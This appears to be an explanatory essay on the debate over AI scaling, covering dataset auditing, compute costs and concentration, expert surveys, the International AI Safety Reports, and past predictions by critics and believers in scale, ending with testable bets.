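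Varoquaux and colleagues are more concerned about what the existing text and images contain. They use Bender and colleagues' term "documentation debt" for datasets that have grown too large for anyone to describe properly. One example is LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images. In 2023 a researcher at Stanford reported that the LAION datasets included child sexual abuse material, and several sites took them down. By then developers had trained dozens of image generators on the datasets.

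Modern training sets are too large for anyone to read. Meta used fifteen trillion tokens to train Llama 3, which would take one person more than 80,000 years to read, day and night. Developers can use a random sample to estimate some things quite accurately, such as the share of text in English, but sampling is much worse for finding rare material. If one image in a million is illegal, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, while a collection of five billion contains about 5,000. Developers can use software to search for known illegal images, but that doesn't help with harm nobody has thought to look for.

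The critique is right that size makes auditing harder, but secrecy is a separate obstacle. Outsiders could find the material in LAION because the dataset was public. They can't inspect the training data of most leading models, and they still couldn't if those datasets were a tenth as large.

Supplying the data also burdens other people. By the time Varoquaux and colleagues wrote their paper, authors, artists and newspapers had sued AI companies for using their work without permission. Companies also hire workers, often in poorer countries, to rate and correct models' answers for a few dollars an hour. The work is repetitive and can be distressing. A large company can easily afford to hire thousands of these workers, but most university groups cannot.

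### Who can afford to take part?

An H100, NVIDIA's most powerful chip when the critique came out, cost up to $40,000. A university group with $100,000 could buy two. At that price, the 100,000 chips that OpenAI says it used to train GPT-6 Astra would cost $4 billion. Varoquaux and colleagues cite a study of this "compute divide", which found that it coincided with a decline in purely academic teams in research that needs a lot of computing power, especially on general-purpose models. The study does not show that the divide caused the decline. Academics may also have left such research because companies pay more, or because they were more interested in questions that need less computation, but cost very likely played some part.

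Start-ups have a similar problem. Some pay cloud companies 80% to 90% of the money they raise in their first funding rounds. Start-ups may also depend on a supplier that competes with them. Jasper, for example, sold a writing tool built on OpenAI's models, and then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did much the same. Varoquaux and colleagues worry that the owners of models and data centres can watch what their customers build and copy the parts that sell.

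These complaints don't depend on whether scale has stopped working. If larger training runs still produce better models, the few companies that can afford those runs have an even bigger advantage. So someone who fears concentrated power may have more reason to worry if the critique is wrong about scale.

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, which is evidence against the view that a few companies control AI. But the largest open models are expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 5,600 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a university would need 70 of them to run one copy, at a cost of up to $2.8 million. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce the cost to about $700,000. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on a single H100. Open models have allowed more companies to compete near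 the frontier, and anyone with rented hardware can study them, but they don't give a small group the means to build such a model.

### Do small developers catch up in the end?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the advantage of big spenders will fade. They imagine one developer who always spends $1,000 on training and another who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods make that computation 2.8 times as effective. In their model, the loss above the unavoidable minimum is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.155.

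The gap between the two models first grows and then shrinks. The table applies their formula to a few dates.

| Years | Small developer spends | Large developer spends | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $45,500 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $113 trillion | 0.01 |

After twenty years the large developer would be spending about as much as the whole world produces in a year, so it would have to slow down long before then. That helps the argument, because it leaves the small developer less to catch up with. A bigger problem is the assumption that both developers benefit equally from better methods. Large companies discover many of these methods and can keep them secret. If they do, the small developer will catch up more slowly, and if no methods spread at all, it may never catch up.

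Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. The gap between the best MMLU-Pro score overall and the best score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had become much smaller. But when they limited models by number of parameters instead of price, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow, though the data were too sparse for a firm conclusion. A low price also doesn't mean that a small developer made the model, since a large company may have trained it at great expense or distilled it from a larger one. The price result is good news for people who use AI on a small budget, but it is much weaker evidence that people can build AI on one.

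Loss may also be the wrong thing to compare. A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether the gap between developers closes depends on how we measure ability. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100% of answers right, both developers approach it and the gap closes. If it has no maximum, the gap usually persists. It closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That quantity grows so slowly that squaring the compute, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, adds only 0.69 to it.

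The gap between the same two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose the small developer's model gets 99% of steps right and the large developer's gets 99.9%, and some years later the figures are 99.9% and 99.99%. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09. But by the formula for long tasks, the length of task that the small developer's model can complete half the time has risen from 69 steps to 693, while the large developer's has risen from 693 to 6,931. The large developer's lead has grown from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

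A chess program on any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer is of no use to someone who only wants to beat people, though it can still help against another program. Fogelson and colleagues expect AI to develop in a similar way, with ability spreading widely in some fields and staying with the biggest spenders in others.

The critique's worry about concentration therefore applies to some uses of AI more than others. A hospital that needs a program to read scans as accurately as a good radiologist will probably have many suppliers to choose from, because greater accuracy would add little. A company that wants an agent to run a research project for months may have to buy it from whoever spends the most on compute. Where only the best can win, as in a bid for a single government contract, the large developer may keep winning even if its lead shrinks to almost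 nothing.

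## What do experts disagree about when they argue over scaling?

How long the biggest spenders keep their lead depends partly on how much more scaling can improve AI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can.

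The question concerned whether scale will be *enough* for AGI, which is a stronger claim than any of the four that "bigger is better" can stand for: that a larger model does better if all else is equal, that most past progress came from scale, that most future progress will too, and that the gains are worth their cost. A researcher can accept all four and still doubt the stronger claim. The result therefore does not necessarily put most experts on the side of Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, though it may seem to.

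### Who answered the survey

AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people. About two-thirds worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Just over half came from North America.

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. TechSpot and others reported that 76% of all 475 respondents doubted scaling, but the 76% is probably a share of the smaller group who answered the AGI question. If only 31% answered it, about 112 of 147 people doubted scaling, and the random error would still be only about seven points either way. Self-selection is the bigger worry because people with strong views about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

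The survey question can also be read in more than one way. TechSpot described it as being about adding computing power and data to current models, but by early 2025 "current approaches" already included reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering. Someone who expected those methods to lead to AGI could have answered "likely" to the survey's question and "unlikely" to TechSpot's version.

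Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents also wanted a lot of symbolic AI, an older approach that uses explicit rules and logic. This seems to come from a question about the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. About 62% said at least half, and 38% said a quarter or less. It's hard to know what half would mean in practice. For example, GPT-6 Astra, a neural network, wrote a program that used explicit rules to search for routes through a maze.

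The survey is good evidence that in early 2025 most academics who answered did not expect scaling up current approaches to produce AGI. It provides little evidence about whether they expected larger models to be better.

### What the International AI Safety Reports conclude

The International AI Safety Reports are reviews of the evidence by large groups of independent experts, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies. In the first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the experts disagreed about whether more resources and refinements of existing techniques would be enough to fix problems such as factual errors, or whether this would take new breakthroughs. They also noted a dispute about whether scaling had brought any progress on causal reasoning.

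The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) attributed recent progress mostly to scaling. It said experts' forecasts differed because they disagreed about how much more scaling could achieve. Some expected it to overcome the remaining weaknesses, such as unreliability on long computer tasks, and others didn't.

The emphasis had shifted by October, when an update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), credited new training techniques with enabling AI to reason step by step and work independently for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, "rather than from increasing model size alone", but it adds that developers kept training larger models. Its description may fit 2025 better than 2026, because it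 considered only evidence from before December 2025 and so predates the steep fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss and the very large training run behind Astra.

The January 2025 edition also projected that, if trends continued, some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Fourfold growth each year would produce roughly these increases (64 times in three years and about 16,000 times in seven). Companies have published too little about their latest models for anyone to check the 2026 figure.

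The 2026 edition presents four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today's. The range fairly reflects expert opinion, but it is of little help to a government that has to plan for one of them.

### Dobbe's argument for simpler systems

A few days after the January 2025 report appeared, Dobbe (2025) objected in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the report treated scaling as potentially crucial to further progress, even though it acknowledged that experts disagree. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, cites Varoquaux and colleagues among the scholars who consider the belief that bigger models are better fundamentally flawed.

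This objection isn't very strong. A person can think scaling will drive progress and still regret it, and the report's experts had to cover a strategy the leading companies were betting on. Dobbe's better argument, about safety, would hold even if scaling worked perfectly.

Dobbe comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its users and procedures. Pilots can safely use an AI weather forecast that is sometimes wrong, because they have live measurements and training for sudden changes. But an accurate face-recognition program can do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. So making a model more reliable doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Engineers have to know what each component should and shouldn't do in its setting.

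With large general-purpose models they can't know this, because of what Dobbe calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole. Companies that build products on somebody else's general model make this worse, because the people who trained the model are far from the people who know the hospital or factory where it will run. Dobbe concludes that for many safety-critical jobs, building simpler models that engineers can design safeguards around would be more logical.

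This bears on the fourth claim, since a loss of understanding is one of the drawbacks of scale. But it's an argument for simple, narrow programs more than for small language models. Nobody can read through a model's parameters, whether there are eight billion or 800 billion, and Dobbe himself says that DeepSeek's more efficient designs leave all the safety concerns in place. Doctors can read through a logistic regression with 28 inputs, but it also has to be accurate enough, because a program they understand still isn't safe if it misses dying patients.

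### Why some researchers expect scaling to fall short

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Now, he says in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He evidently accepts that scale drove progress in the second period. He disputes the third claim, that scale will remain the main source of progress, though he still expects to need a lot of compute.

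Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Fortune (2025) reported. He also disputes the third claim, but only for this kind of model. He objects to what the models learn from and what they predict. A language model predicts the next token, and a video model of the same type has to predict every pixel, including irrelevant details such as the exact movement of leaves behind a passing car. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, first compresses its input into a more abstract summary and then predicts how the summary will change. A second component would act, learn from the results and use these predictions to plan.

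Some early evidence supports the idea. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command. But moving objects is a long way from human-level intelligence, and nobody has shown that the design can match language models at law or programming.

Richard Sutton puts more weight on learning from experience. "The Bitter Lesson" warned researchers against building human knowledge into their programs, and one can read it as a warning against language models too, because they start from an enormous amount of human writing. On this view, a system should try things in the world, see what happens and keep learning. Sutton therefore agrees only in part with the critics of scale. He disputes that larger models of human text are the way to make progress, but his lesson still favours whichever method makes the best use of growing computation.

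An article in Transformer uses driving to show how much more experience AI systems need than people do. Its author needed 50 hours of supervised driving before she could take her test in Florida, while cars from the self-driving taxi company Waymo have driven more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, her 50 hours come to 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 100,000 times as far. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Waymo's cars drove many of those miles to carry passengers rather than for training, and a teenager has already spent years learning how things move. The gap would still be very large after any reasonable correction.

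Gary Marcus thinks AI still needs structure, meaning explicit models of the world and rules that a system can apply reliably. Like Sutskever and LeCun, he agrees that larger models have done increasingly impressive things. He disputes the third claim and, in his criticism of Meta's and xAI's spending, the fourth.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI study, also criticises the vast investments in scaling, according to TechSpot. Unlike most of these critics, Sara Hooker also disputes that scale deserves most of the credit for recent progress.

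All these critics could accept the first claim. Their doubts about the third claim rest on real weaknesses in current models, but those weaknesses alone don't show that scale won't fix them. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon and calls that prediction a hunch.

### What do believers in scale expect?

In 2022 some researchers held that scale was enough. DeepMind's paper on Gato, a single model that could play games, chat and control a robot arm, said that a more capable successor could come from "scaling data, compute and parameters". Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind researcher, announced that the game was over and everything was now about scale.

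Few people today argue that larger models alone will lead to AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Neither prediction implies that larger models would be enough, and both companies were already investing in reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, announced at the start of 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world", a plan that combines LeCun's interest in world models with a belief in size.

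Both sides have money at stake. Fortune notes that forecasts that AGI will arrive soon help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Among the sceptics, LeCun has founded AMI Labs to pursue his alternative, and others have also left the large laboratories to start companies. These companies need investors to believe that language models will run into a limit.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether the current trend of improvement will continue from the question of whether it leads to AGI. People on both sides tend to merge the two. A critic may expect language models to improve for another decade but never be able to learn a new job as a person does. *Position* (2026), which favours AI agents, takes a milder version of this view. It accepts that scaling is effective but argues that the returns are shrinking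 and that the next advance will have to come from systems of agents.

Most participants therefore expect both new ideas and very large computers, but they disagree about how much has to change. Amodei and Altman expect to build on language models, while LeCun wants to replace them.

Even if scale alone isn't enough, believers in scale can also reply that larger models might become good enough at research to find the missing ideas themselves. The most sceptical view, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it, is that current designs may be unable even to invent the designs that would lead to AGI.

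### How did earlier predictions turn out?

In 2020, when many researchers considered GPT-3 a disappointment, Gwern predicted that once researchers had a design that scales, they would only need to train ever larger networks. He was right about the direction, since most leading models are still based on the Transformer and have kept improving with more compute. But researchers needed more than larger networks, because post-training and better data have also turned out to matter a great deal.

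His 2022 *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* made more specific predictions for the next two years, and he later added notes on some of the outcomes.

| Prediction in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dense models will not get larger than Google's PaLM | Right, as far as public figures show |
| Neural networks will take over from decision trees on tables of data | Right for many tables, though later than he expected |
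| AI will learn to generate video | Right |
| Automated proofs in mathematics may be close to a sudden improvement | Right, with the most striking results after 2024 |
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong; ChatGPT came out within months |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Too pessimistic, to judge by Waymo's 200 million miles |
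| Large image models will resist inputs designed to fool them | Unproven; Gwern says researchers abandoned the question |
| Models will learn continually while in use | Gwern says research supports it, but nobody uses it in practice |

That is a good record for such specific predictions, though Gwern graded some of them himself and can be generous. For example, he doubted that the usual mixture-of-experts design was right. Nearly all the leading open-weight models now use mixtures of experts, but he counts himself right because today's versions differ so much from those of 2021.

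The last two rows matter most for the dispute with sceptics because they cover robustness and continual learning, two of the abilities that sceptics say scale will not provide. Four years later, neither row's prediction has clearly come true.

Marcus made nearly the opposite forecast in a 2022 post. He predicted that "scaling maximalism", the belief that scale without fundamentally new ideas could lead to AGI, would fail, and described three ways this might happen.

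The first was a shortage of data. A recent proof had suggested that language models would need an infeasible amount of text to learn what sentences mean. Marcus warned that the proof made too many assumptions to be conclusive. Models have since become far better at following instructions and answering questions, whether or not they understand them.

The second was a shortage of compute. Marcus cited a manuscript, to which he was contributing, which estimated that scaling up for BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, would take just over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so that would be about 1,000 terawatt-hours, twice what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Models have since improved enormously without a training run nearly that large. The calculation may have been right for the methods of 2022, but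 if so, it shows that better methods can quickly make such a limit irrelevant.

The third was that some important tasks might not improve with scale. If someone asks whether you left fingerprints and you reply "I wore gloves", you mean no. On a test of such implied meanings, the best model got 80.6% right, and size made little difference for most models. Marcus thought that levelling off at 80% on even one task like this could mean "game over" for scaling. But one best score from one moment can't show that performance has levelled off. As with the proverbs in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a flat or falling curve among 2022 models was a poor guide to how later models would perform.

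The obstacles Marcus described did not stop progress, but his main prediction hasn't failed. OpenAI greeted Astra in September 2026 as the start of an "AGI era", a label others dispute. Even if Astra deserved the label, Marcus could reply that scale alone hadn't produced it, since it also relied on reinforcement learning, long reasoning and software tools. That reply would be fair, but his prediction is hard to disprove because no company is likely ever to test scale alone.

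Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case in "AI scaling myths", a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They argued that scaling laws forecast only how well a model will predict text, and that no law guarantees new abilities will keep appearing as its predictions improve. If models can't do much beyond the tasks in their training text, adding more text will stop helping once it no longer adds new tasks. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

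They also warned that a trend can stop without any sign in the trend itself. Processor speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that faster clocks cost too much and no longer helped much. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, largely because buyers came to care more about fuel use. Engineers could have raised speeds further in both cases, but companies no longer had a good business reason to do it.

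Narayanan and Kapoor applied this to AI in several predictions:

- **Training compute would continue to grow, even for small models.** This was right. They had noticed that Meta used about 20 times as much compute for the smallest Llama 3 as for the original Llama of similar size.
- **Companies would have little reason to build bigger models.** This described 2025 well, when GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. It looks weaker for 2026, when open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot released much larger models.
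- **Scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left, or might already be over.** OpenAI's figures for its pre-training loss suggest that it wasn't over, although they don't separate compute from better data and methods. The prediction was too broad to be wrong.
- **Models would improve through self-play, or practice without human examples, in only a few subjects.** They named programming as a promising one. Reinforcement learning has since worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so they identified the right condition. But those few subjects produced much of the progress of the next two years.

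They also pointed out that language models did poorly on tests of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 have since made that evidence out of date. They took company heads' efforts to play down AGI as a possible sign of a plateau, but within a year Altman and Amodei were talking AGI up again.

In these forecasts, the believers look more accurate about whether models would keep improving, but the critics did better when they said that the improvement would depend on more than size. Whether current designs can lead to AGI is still an open question, so neither side can claim it as a success.

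### What could they bet on?

AGI would make a poor subject for a bet, because two people who agreed about everything a model could do might still disagree about whether it was AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Google wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a definition that requires AI to do any economically valuable job as well as any person.

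The first claim would be a poor subject too, because almost everyone, including most critics, would be on the same side.

Experts disagree about what the next large increase in pre-training would achieve. If OpenAI trained a model with ten times Astra's pre-training compute and the same post-training, believers in scale would expect it to do valuable work that Astra couldn't do at any level of effort. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that it would mostly improve on tasks that its training text covered better than Astra's did. To test these predictions, OpenAI would have to disclose the compute, and someone outside the company would have to write the test after the training data had been collected.

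Experts could also bet on whether skills learned in subjects where software can check the answer carry over to other subjects. For example, a company could double its reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, then test whether the model also gives better advice on a divorce or a struggling business. So far, training in one subject has raised one model's scores on tests in other subjects and lowered another's. Consistent gains would be strong evidence that companies can keep improving general ability by adding compute. Without them, companies would need a reliable way to grade each kind of work, which takes people and time as well as chips.

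LeCun and Sutton might prefer a bet about learning on the job. The Decoder reports that the AAAI study identified several basic shortcomings, including an inability to learn continually, poor long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory of events. Astra can work out the rules of a new game in a few moves, but what it learns stays in the record of that session and doesn't change its parameters. A firm could settle the bet by giving a model and a new employee the same job for three months, without the developer retraining the model. The critics would expect the employee to improve much more. Believers in scale might answer that a large enough model with good notes doesn't need to change its parameters. The result would show whether notes are a good enough substitute.

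LeCun's view that the kind of model matters more than its size could also be tested directly. AMI Labs could train a world model with the same compute as a leading language-based system and test both on controlling a robot in unfamiliar homes. A clear win for the world model would support his view, but it wouldn't be a reason to keep models small, because the obvious next step would be to make the world model larger.

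The disagreement with the greatest consequences is over whether human researchers or language models will find the missing ideas. If a language model proposed and tested the design that replaced it, LeCun would be right that language models weren't enough, but the companies that paid to scale them up would still have reached the better design.
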